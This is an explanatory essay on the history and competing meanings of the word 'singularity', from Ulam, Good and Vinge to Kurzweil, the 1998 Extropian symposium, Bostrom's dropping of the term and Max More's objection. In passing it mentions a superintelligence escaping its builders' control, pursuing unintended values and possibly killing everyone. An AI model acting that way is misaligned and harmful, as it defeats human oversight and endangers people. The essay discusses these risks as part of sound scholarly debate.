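# The word "singularity" and the objection that it mixes technological utopia with religious end-time belief

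## What does "the singularity" mean, and where does the word come from?

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a break in history that some writers expect once there is an intelligence greater than human intelligence, in most versions a machine. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and the books of the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public. By 2026 the people who run AI companies commonly talked about it. That July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity".

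The word "singularity" has had critics for decades, including some who take the forecast seriously. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on superintelligence (an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field), advised people to stop using the word. Max More, a philosopher who helped found the modern transhumanist movement, objected to the idea behind it. Both complained, in different ways, that it mixes hopes for technology with much older religious hopes for the end of the age. Whether they were right depends partly on what the word means, and it has several meanings because almost everyone who passed it on changed it slightly.

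### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The history of "singularity" in this sense starts with an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on early electronic computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these give the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

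That sentence is the only evidence. It is a paraphrase that gives no date for the conversation or the event, and it leaves open which of the two men came up with the word. It does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in abstract science altogether, so the conversation may have been as much about changing values as about machinery. When Ulam (1957) sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, he mentioned that he had "written in haste" to meet a deadline, though he still expected to make changes. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. One of the two men may have been making a joke about this meaning, but nobody can tell now.

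The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity, which he called an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and so on. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to an earlier paper that Good wrote in 1959.

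Much of Good's argument follows from his definition. A machine that beats people at every intellectual task must also beat them at designing machines. The definition doesn't settle how fast the improvements would come or how long they would continue, since each one might be harder to find than the last. An explosion requires ability to grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and people who accept the rest of Good's argument still disagree about whether it would.

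Vernor Vinge put the word and the mechanism together. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and he remembered first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, where he compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was writing partly as a novelist, and he thought that an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

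Vinge (1993) gave the fuller statement ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He expected technology to create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" by one of several routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Once such minds drove progress, it would be much faster and would include creating still more intelligent minds.

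The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now only a few years away.

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He also quoted Good at length, including two points that later retellings often omit. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

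Kurzweil (2005) printed the same passage in *The Singularity Is Near* but cut it off just before that condition. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change becomes so fast and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He attributed this change to what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps people to make the next one. He expected machines to redesign themselves, much as Good had, but in his account people merge with the machines rather than being left behind. He also credited von Neumann with the observation that human progress is exponential, although Ulam's sentence describes acceleration without specifying a law of growth.

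Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 by projecting when computing capacity will far exceed that of all human brains. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs his calculation. By the early 2030s, a thousand dollars should buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, it will add 10²⁶ computations per second each year, which is about Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars should buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so the same annual spending would add a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

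Kurzweil placed the singularity at the point when he expected machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence a billionfold. AI Impacts questioned why the break should come then and not in the early 2030s, when he expected the two to be equal, and it is hard to see why it should. The growth he projected is smooth, so the date depends on the threshold he chose. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still expected the singularity around 2045.

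### Accelerating change, intelligence explosion, prediction horizon

These writers were making at least three different claims under one word. Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress keeps speeding up. This is the core of Kurzweil's case and the nearest thing to what Ulam reported. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence as each generation of machines designs a better one, which is Good's idea and the driving force in Vinge's essay. A prediction horizon is a point in the future beyond which people supposedly cannot foresee anything useful. Vinge cared about this a good deal, and in an interview that Elon University reproduces he gave it as his reason for choosing the word: past that point, he said, things are "completely unknowable". (Bostrom and More have each drawn up a list of senses of their own.)

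One of these claims could be true without the others. If human engineers kept doubling the speed of computers every two years for the next century, but no machine ever learned to design a better machine, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion. There need be no prediction horizon either, at least for computing, because people could extend the trend to estimate roughly how fast the computers of 2100 would be.

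Suppose that technology has stood still for fifty years, and then one laboratory writes a program that improves its own design, with each new version improving itself again, all within a month. That would be an intelligence explosion with no accelerating change before it. A prediction horizon might or might not follow. If the builders had managed to set the program's goals and those goals stayed the same, they could predict a fair amount about the outcome but not the steps, just as a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win.

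People who use the word do split along these lines. Kurzweil wrote that he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the singularity, and he spent much of a long book describing what would come after it, so he can hardly have believed in a strict prediction horizon. Altman announced that the singularity had arrived, but in the same remarks he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is little more than accelerating change.

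These claims also need different evidence. A chart of falling computer prices supports the claim that change is accelerating. It is only indirect evidence about whether machines will design better machines, and it is no evidence that the future past some date is unknowable.

### What the word means in mathematics

The word "singularity" was used in mathematics before it was applied to technology. It means a point at which a function stops being well behaved, often because its value grows without limit. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows past any number, and at zero it has no value. Physicists speak of a singularity at the centre of a black hole, where their equations give infinite density. The event horizon is the separate boundary, finite in size, that hides the inside of the black hole from outside observers. Discussions of the technological singularity tend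 to conflate the two, using the name of the centre for an idea of the unknowable that comes from the horizon.

Does fast growth lead to a singularity in this sense? Exponential growth never does. A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size:

dx/dt = rx

The solution is x = x₀·eʳᵗ, where x₀ is the starting amount. With x₀ = 1 and r = 0.02, or growth of 2 percent a year, x doubles about every 35 years. It reaches about 2.7 after fifty years and nearly half a billion after a thousand, but there is no date on which it becomes infinite.

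Hyperbolic growth is another matter. Here the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the size:

dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt, and turning that over gives

x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

The bottom of the fraction falls to zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), when x becomes infinite. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02, this happens in year 50. Both curves start at the same height and slope, and they are hard to tell apart for the first decade.

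| Year | Exponential growth (r = 0.02) | Hyperbolic growth (k = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, and the whole infinite series takes 50 years. Mathematicians call growth that reaches infinity at a definite date a finite-time singularity.

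Kurzweil mostly forecasts exponential growth, and in places he argues for "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Both remain finite at every date, so his theory does not predict a curve like 1/x, which he uses as an illustration. He acknowledged this in 2005, writing that growth rates would remain finite, though extraordinarily large. In 2024 he wrote that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for people's inability to grasp so radical a change with their present intelligence.

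In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge denied claiming that anything becomes infinite and conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name "singularity". He had wanted to borrow from mathematics and physics the idea of "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. This is a modest and sensible use of the term, because when a formula gives an infinite answer for something in the real world, people usually conclude that the formula stops applying before that point.

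### Friday, 13 November 2026

One forecast did involve a true mathematical singularity, and its date has just passed. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

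Von Foerster and his colleagues began their reasoning with fruit flies, which multiply in a milk bottle until crowding slows and then stops the population's growth. They suggested that people might do the opposite, because people communicate and form coalitions against nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, with better technology and better odds of survival. If so, the growth rate should rise as the population rises. They wrote this as dN/dt = a₀·N^(1+1/k), where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

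The fit gave k = 0.99, which makes the exponent almost exactly 2 and the equation effectively the hyperbolic one. Solved, it gives N = 179 billion divided by (years left until doomsday)^0.99. The typical error over two millennia was about 7 percent. The best value for doomsday was 2026.87, the middle of November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. The paper, published two years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, refers to "the interesting singularity" at that date, using the word in its strict sense.

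It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant their prediction. The date they chose, a Friday the thirteenth, is suspiciously convenient, and they assured readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because "they will be squeezed to death". But they had a real argument for controlling population growth, and the press took notice. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* distinguished von Foerster from the mystic who has had a shattering revelation, since he had used equations to predict the end of the world.

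The equation's population predictions held up well for a long time. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the population was still above the equation's curve in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. Yet Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the equation's failure to a slowdown in population growth that began in the 1960s.

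Both accounts can be true, because the formula's growth rate keeps rising, from about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent by 1994 and 99 percent with one year to go. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then declined. That kept the total above the curve for some thirty years, until the curve rose more steeply and passed it.

On 13 November 2026 the world held about 8.3 billion people. The formula had already called for more than 26 billion at the start of 2020. Nor does the margin of error rescue it. If one moves doomsday to the latest date within the margin, in the middle of 2032, and leaves the rest of the formula alone, there should be some 33 billion people alive now. (Some retellings online have the curve tracking the size of the world economy. The 1960 paper is about people.)

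The episode belongs to the history of the singularity because the equation contains a feedback loop in which more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. Alexander argues that the loop broke when richer societies stopped using their gains to raise more children, and that AI might restore it by letting money buy more researchers. If it did, growth could become hyperbolic again for a time, but it would not become infinite, for the same reason that the population did not.

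### The religious vocabulary

The dispute over the singularity uses several terms from theology. "Doomsday" is an old English name for the Last Judgement. Eschatology is religious teaching about the last things and the final fate of the world. Apocalypticism is the belief that a corrupt present age will soon end and a perfected one will replace it. Millenarianism is the expectation of a coming golden age, and takes its name from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation.

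Christians who look forward to that reign disagree about when Christ will return. Premillennialists believe he will return before the thousand years, when God suddenly intervenes to remake a world that human effort has not improved. Postmillennialists believe he will return afterwards, and that people will gradually build the golden age through preaching and reform. Some Protestants, mostly premillennialists, also believe in the Rapture, when believers will suddenly rise from the earth to meet Christ.

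Scholars of religion also apply these terms to beliefs that involve no god. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, Crockford (2021) uses "technological millenarianism" for the belief that new technology will bring a golden age or destroy humanity. The hopeful version is a techno-utopia, a world perfected by technology. Crockford suggests reading it as a kind of postmillennialism, since people gradually create the golden age themselves. This reading fits accelerating change fairly well but fits an intelligence explosion less well, because people may do the preparatory work gradually, but the change itself arrives all at once.

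### The transhumanists and the 1998 symposium

Much of the early argument about the singularity took place among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and the capacity of the brain. One transhumanist group, the Extropians, formed in California in the late 1980s around Max More and the magazine *Extropy*. They used the word "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. They did much of their arguing on an email list.

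In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that thousands of conversations about the singularity had ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point closely. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good. Thirteen people sent comments, including Bostrom and More but not Good. Vinge answered each of them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list.

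Hanson's contributors were mostly sympathetic readers. In Vinge's earlier experience, most people had doubted that a machine could ever match a human mind. The contributors were readier to accept that it could, and they most often objected to his prediction horizon, the claim that a world with superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge still leaned towards this strong claim but found it easier to defend a milder one, that progress in such a world would be less understandable than past progress.

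Hanson wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept clever people from thinking past a certain point. Borrowing a comparison from another contributor, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, he said people used the word to shut down inquiry, as Christians do when they call something the will of God. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to think past that point. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds himself, and that if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it, doing so was "a matter of life and death".

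## Why did Nick Bostrom advise against the word?

Bostrom was one of thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, when he used the word "singularity" freely. Sixteen years later he gave it up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that machines may come to far surpass human intelligence, perhaps very quickly, and that people who have not prepared for this could lose everything. He discussed the word in two sentences near the start of the book.

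### The passage in *Superintelligence*

Chapter 1 opens with economic history. Growth has sped up in jumps, and Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in each era: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years among farmers and 6.3 years in industrial society. Farming cut the doubling time by a factor of about 250, and industry cut it by a factor of about 140. Another jump of that size would reduce it to between nine and sixteen days, which Bostrom gives as about two weeks.

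Kurzweil would have built on a pattern like this, but Bostrom says in his first paragraph that he does not place much weight on it, and that his book is not about technological acceleration, exponential growth or "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'".

A few pages later, Bostrom mentions that Vinge, Kurzweil and others have made the idea of a singularity popular, then complains that the word "has been used confusedly in many disparate senses" and has acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". The "yet" marks a small joke, since "unholy" here means "awful" but "millenarian" is a religious term. Because most of these meanings and connotations have nothing to do with his argument, he proposes to drop the word "in favor of more precise terminology".

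Bostrom keeps the part of the idea that interests him, the possibility of an intelligence explosion and especially of machine superintelligence. He then quotes Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, including the condition about docility that Kurzweil left out. He writes that an intelligence explosion would carry major risks to human survival and would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were known to be only moderately small.

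So Bostrom rejected the word "singularity" but kept the forecast, and readers understood this. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who reviewed the book at length, took Bostrom to be arguing that advanced AI may threaten human existence and that governments should regulate its development heavily, perhaps restricting it to a small set of approved researchers.

### Would ambiguity be reason enough?

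Bostrom's two sentences contain a short argument:

1. Writers use "singularity" in many different senses.
2. The word also has utopian and millenarian connotations.
3. Most of these senses and connotations are irrelevant to the case that *Superintelligence* makes.
4. More precise terms exist for the part that is relevant.
5. So the book will be clearer without the word.

Ambiguity does damage when two senses of a word are close enough to be swapped in the middle of an argument. Otherwise, it is not usually a reason to drop the word. "Cell" means different things to a biologist and a prison governor, but the context nearly always shows which is meant.

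Arguments that use the word "singularity" are unusually likely to switch between its senses by mistake, because most of those senses concern the same machines in the same few decades. For example, someone might argue that the falling price of computing shows that the singularity is near, that the singularity is the time when machines start to design their own successors, and that machines will therefore soon do so. The falling price is evidence of accelerating change, but the conclusion is about an intelligence explosion, and only the word connects the two.

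A writer can settle what "singularity" refers to by defining it, but a definition has little power over what the word brings to mind. A reader can agree on page 4 that it will mean only an intelligence explosion, and by page 100 still be looking forward to something glorious. Bostrom called the connotations "irrelevant", but for his book they are also misleading. Millenarians hope for a golden age, while much of *Superintelligence* is about how an intelligence explosion could kill everyone.

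The claim of irrelevance ties the argument to a particular kind of book. A historian of Kurzweil's following could not do without the word, because the utopian hopes are part of the subject. Strictly speaking, Bostrom was setting a policy for his own book, and it is good advice for other writers only if they are after the same thing. The policy also needs somewhere to go. If Good had never written about an "intelligence explosion", a writer who gave up "singularity" would have had to invent a name or repeat a long description each time. (Whether the replacements stayed free of the old connotations is another matter.)

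Bostrom does not argue in the passage that the forecast is false because it sounds religious. He could consider the millenarian aura entirely undeserved and still want to avoid the word, as a surgeon might avoid a term that frightens patients about a safe operation.

### Three ideas in 1998

The complaint about "many disparate senses" goes back to Hanson's symposium. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity and Predictability*, said that he agreed closely with much of what Vinge had written and thought the singularity one of the more likely scenarios, though not a certainty. But he noted that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, had used the term for at least three things:

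- **Verticality**: a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability**: a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except maybe what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that superhuman AI would arrive, that technology would race ahead, and that people could not foresee the results. Bostrom could not tell whether all three claims were part of the definition of "singularity". In his example, the first two come true, but people have foreseen the results reasonably well. One person could then say that there had been no singularity, and another that there had been one but Vinge had misdescribed it, even if they agreed about every event. Bostrom called this a "purely verbal question", but he wanted an answer so that people would not talk past each other.

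In that comment, Bostrom considered what would happen if people developed advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) without superintelligence. He thought technology would advance very fast by today's standards, but there would be no singularity, because people would still need a long time to design complicated machines. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce one. In both cases the outcome depends on whether there is a superintelligence, which suggests he could have made nearly the same point without the word "singularity".

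### "A mental block"

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because it tends "to create a mental block". Unpredictability is a much stronger claim than ignorance, because it means that people don't know much about the world after the singularity and also can't find out.

Bostrom argued that if Unpredictability were true, there would be no reason to try to make the singularity go well. If one laboratory spent ten years trying to make its AI care about people and another did not bother, most people would expect the first laboratory's AI to be safer. Someone who fully believed in Unpredictability could not expect this, because on that view nobody could know how anything done before the singularity would affect what came after.

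Defining "the singularity" as the point past which nothing is foreseeable also protects the claim of unpredictability from criticism. A person who offers a forecast about it seems to have misunderstood the term, when in fact they are disputing a claim about the world.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to begin colonising space in a sphere that grew at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He therefore disagreed with Vinge, who had suggested that people see no sign of alien civilisations because the advanced ones are too strange to interact with. If there were many competing superintelligences, Bostrom thought some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic reasoning.

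In his most ambitious forecast, Bostrom argued that anyone who knew the values of the people who built the first superintelligences could predict a good deal about the world that followed. People will create these minds, or perhaps become them, so they should be able to influence what the minds want. With very advanced technology, the minds will be good at making the world fit their wishes. Bostrom imagined a small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrived. Each track would lead towards a world containing as much as possible of whatever those values favoured. He allowed that a superintelligence might want only to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one like that.

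Someone could know that a civilisation will maximise pleasure without knowing which arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure or what that pleasure would feel like. In this sense, Bostrom granted, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But an outsider could still predict many of the things they did.

In 1998 Bostrom expected a superintelligence to share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. By 2014 he thought that mistake would be very easy to make, because programmers were nowhere near being able to express a concept like "morally right" in code. This makes the builders' intentions weaker evidence of what values a superintelligence would have.

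It does not support Unpredictability, though, because "A carelessly built superintelligence will probably not do what its builders wanted" is itself a useful prediction. *Superintelligence* would have little point without such predictions. In its first chapter, Bostrom hopes that people will gain enough mastery over an intelligence explosion "to make the detonation survivable", which assumes they can foresee that some approaches are better than others.

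### What the other contributors said

Hanson borrowed the comparison with "the Will of God" from a longer complaint by Sandberg, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted in his own comment. Sandberg had also counted three kinds of singularity, but a different three. In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is when the curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off. The Wall is another name for the prediction horizon.

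Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because it was the most overwhelming. He thought it was all too easy to give it "eschatological overtones" and see it as destiny, which left many people feeling helpless. Bostrom's worry about steering is similar, but his reader gives up because nobody can know which action would help, rather than because the event seems too large and too certain for any action to matter, as in Sandberg's account.

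His list is also good evidence of how confused the vocabulary had become. Bostrom reported that people used "singularity" to mean progress that becomes extremely fast, which he called Verticality. Sandberg reported that they also used it to mean the point where progress starts to slow down, which he called the Inflexion Point.

Vinge claimed that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He relied heavily on comparisons with animals, arguing that people would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people can and already have sciences that describe many kinds of mind. He argued that whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can handle abstract ideas and how much it knows about minds.

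Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' list, thought that even insects do better than the analogy suggests. A butterfly behaves as if it had a crude model of the world in which large animals are threats. Some of the people it meets do try to catch it, so the model works within its limits. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain, as long as it shows that some futures are more likely than others. Known physics already rules out a few, since even a superintelligence almost certainly could not send a signal faster than light.

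These replies make it very hard to defend the claim that a superintelligence would be totally unknowable, though they do not show that people could foresee its inventions or its reasons. Vinge did not really try to defend that claim. He said that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only some intuitions, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind but have extraordinarily good intuition, because a vast unconscious apparatus would feed it answers.

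He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

### Hanson gives up

On 7 September 1998, the day after the open discussion began, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". But he wanted to hear an argument for how soon and how fast Vinge expected change to come. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that if humanity's descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, they might well create superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to picture now. Vinge expected superhuman AI within decades and a comparable transformation within a few years after that.

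The nearest thing he could find in Vinge's writing was the idea that progress gets faster when the thinking runs on faster processors. He had two objections. Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become any faster. And computers had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it. (Finney replied that there might still have been too little computing power in the world to make much difference.)

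Hanson could not keep the discussion on this point. In a thread called *Human AI to superhuman*, he complained that such debates quickly turned into lists of possibilities and that no single view got enough scrutiny to make progress. He had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

One of his opponents was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young contributor to the list and later a leading researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought that Vinge was right but too abstract, and that nobody could debate the idea until someone proposed a specific model of it. He also rejected Hanson's whole approach. Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and that his own question was about "Earth's Singularity".

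This exchange explains much of the trouble with the word. Hanson treated "the singularity" as one author's idea, which that author could state and defend. Yudkowsky treated it as a future event that anyone could describe in their own way. The phrase fits Yudkowsky's view better, since "the" suggests that there is exactly one such event and that people with quite different theories must all be describing it.

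After more than a week, Vinge sent the list his two statements again, with a range of scenarios that included fast and slow transitions. He thought the second most likely outcome was that there would be no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage very complex software. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold people's attention, but Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

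That verdict is a little harsh. Vinge's two statements could turn out to be false, as his own scenario of failure shows. But they don't cover how fast the change would be, the topic Hanson most wanted to discuss. The episode is some of the best evidence for Bostrom's later complaint, because Hanson had restricted the subject to Vinge's use of the word and Vinge was there to answer questions, yet they could not agree on what they were debating.

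### Other names for it

Several contributors would have liked to replace the word. Peter McCluskey thought its mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden leap when they should expect an S-shaped curve. He hoped it was not too late to rename the idea "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence" because nobody would take it to mean that something becomes infinite. He thought its greatest weakness was perhaps that people sometimes associate the word with religious transformations. McCluskey's proposal was meant to discourage apocalyptic thinking, but "the transcendence" would have replaced a mathematical term with a religious one. His alternative, "transcension", was Sandberg's name for the version he thought most dangerous.

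Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, preferred the term "Concept Horizon". A horizon lies in different places for different observers and recedes as they approach it. Chislenko thought the development of civilisation had already passed beyond what most people could predict. This makes the idea much less dramatic, since there is no longer a single date on which everything changes.

Vinge objected to "horizon" for a related reason. The metaphor implies that the traveller who reaches the horizon is the same person who set out, and he doubted that anyone's identity would survive so large a change. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child could be called an enhanced embryo, but that would miss what had happened. He conceded that "horizon" had the advantage of implying that change continues.

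Broderick called his version "the Spike", after the shape of the curve on a graph, and More expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity. Each new name implied a theory about what would happen, which may be why none of them replaced the old one. Someone who says "horizon" is siding with Chislenko against Vinge, whereas "singularity" was vague enough for all of them to use. That vagueness helped start the discussion, though it later made their disagreements hard to resolve.

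### Later attempts to sort the meanings

Yudkowsky came to accept the need for distinctions. In his 2007 essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", he separated Accelerating Change, which he associated with Kurzweil, from the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). Sandberg's 2010 survey of models of the singularity has a longer list, including infinite progress, a collapse caused by growing complexity, and the inflexion point from his earlier scheme. His main groups still match Bostrom's 1998 groups fairly well.

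| What the claim is about | Bostrom, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Sandberg, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Verticality | Accelerating Change | Accelerating change |
| Minds greater than human | Superintelligence | Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence explosion; emergence of superintelligence |
| Limits of foresight | Unpredictability | Event Horizon | Prediction horizon |

The entries in a row are not quite synonyms. Accelerating change is a trend that may run for centuries, while Verticality is a moment when the curve is nearly upright. A smooth exponential has no such moment, as the growth equations in the previous section show. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach superintelligence, but human engineers might also build a superintelligence through slow, ordinary research.

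Yudkowsky kept the three claims apart and also argued that their bolder forms contradict each other. If smooth curves let people predict with some precision when technologies will arrive, the future is to that extent not hidden behind an event horizon. He was annoyed by people who blended the three claims, and more annoyed by a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which he blamed on people who had heard about the singularity third-hand and had picked up only the expectation that something enormous was coming. He wanted to protect the three ideas from this fourth meaning, but Bostrom, writing seven years later, evidently thought the word could no longer be saved.

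Separating the meanings also showed that some had been studied more than others. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky agrees with Sandberg's survey that there had been several attempts to write formulas for sharp speedups in economic or technological growth, but very little formal work on Good's thesis itself. While all the meanings shared the name "singularity", a model of economic growth could be mistaken for a model of self-improving machines. Once Yudkowsky had isolated Good's thesis, he could say that it depends on how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

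### Chalmers kept the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, by contrast, used the word but limited it to one meaning. His paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" came out in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, four years before *Superintelligence*. Chalmers acknowledged that people use the word loosely for any rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and strictly for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He said he would use it only in an intermediate sense, for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

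His argument had three main steps. The first is that human-level AI will exist before long. The second is that, if it does, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow. The third is that AI of that kind will soon be followed by AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop.

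A critic can attack any step of Chalmers's argument without asking what "singularity" means, because none of the steps contains the word. The word did not stop Bostrom from using the paper either. *Superintelligence* cites it for an argument that human engineers should be able to achieve what blind evolution has already achieved once. So Chalmers's policy worked well among philosophers who read the definitions, and it also helped people looking for work on the singularity find his paper.

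Vinge had also defined the word, in two statements, but his definition lasted less than two weeks. He was writing for an email list of enthusiasts who had their own ideas about the singularity. Chalmers was writing a long academic paper, so he could define the word early and rely on that definition throughout.

Bostrom was writing for a wide public, many of whom had met the idea through Kurzweil or newspaper articles about him. Such readers see the title before any definition, and they may later come across the book's claims in a review or quotation that leaves the definition out. That is a good reason to drop the word. He still had to mention "the singularity" in his opening paragraph and again a few pages later, if only to tell people who came looking for it which part of it he meant to discuss.

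## What did Max More object to in the idea?

Max More objected to the forecast itself, unlike Bostrom, who only stopped using the word. More still wrote that he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence, and he made his criticism from inside the movement. In *A conversation with Max More*, his old friend Giulio Prisco recalls that More started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 to set out ideas about life extension, space and intelligence systematically.

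More explained how he came to these views in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a written exchange between the two men. He was interested in "psychic stuff" in his early teens, but as he learned more science, he stopped believing in it and in traditional religion. "With those paths to any form of transcendence closed", he decided that people could overcome their limits only through science and technology. So he knew from his own experience that a technological hope can take the place of a religious one.

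### The 1998 comment

More wrote very little about religion in his comment for Hanson's symposium. He wrote that the singularity combines technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". This makes the idea powerfully attractive, and he thought it needed critical examination for that reason. He did not compare it with Christianity in any detail or suggest that the resemblance made it false. The rest of the comment is about computers, companies and money.

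He picked out two assumptions in Vinge's account:

1. Once AI reaches the human level, superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically.
2. Once there is an intelligence greater than human, everything will change within hours or days, or at most a few weeks.

More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he did not see why it should lead straight to superintelligence. Running such an AI faster would give what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", but it would not change the kind of mind it was. Vinge himself had pointed out that a dog would not learn chess by thinking faster. Similarly, a sped-up human would still have a limited imagination and lose track of long chains of reasoning.

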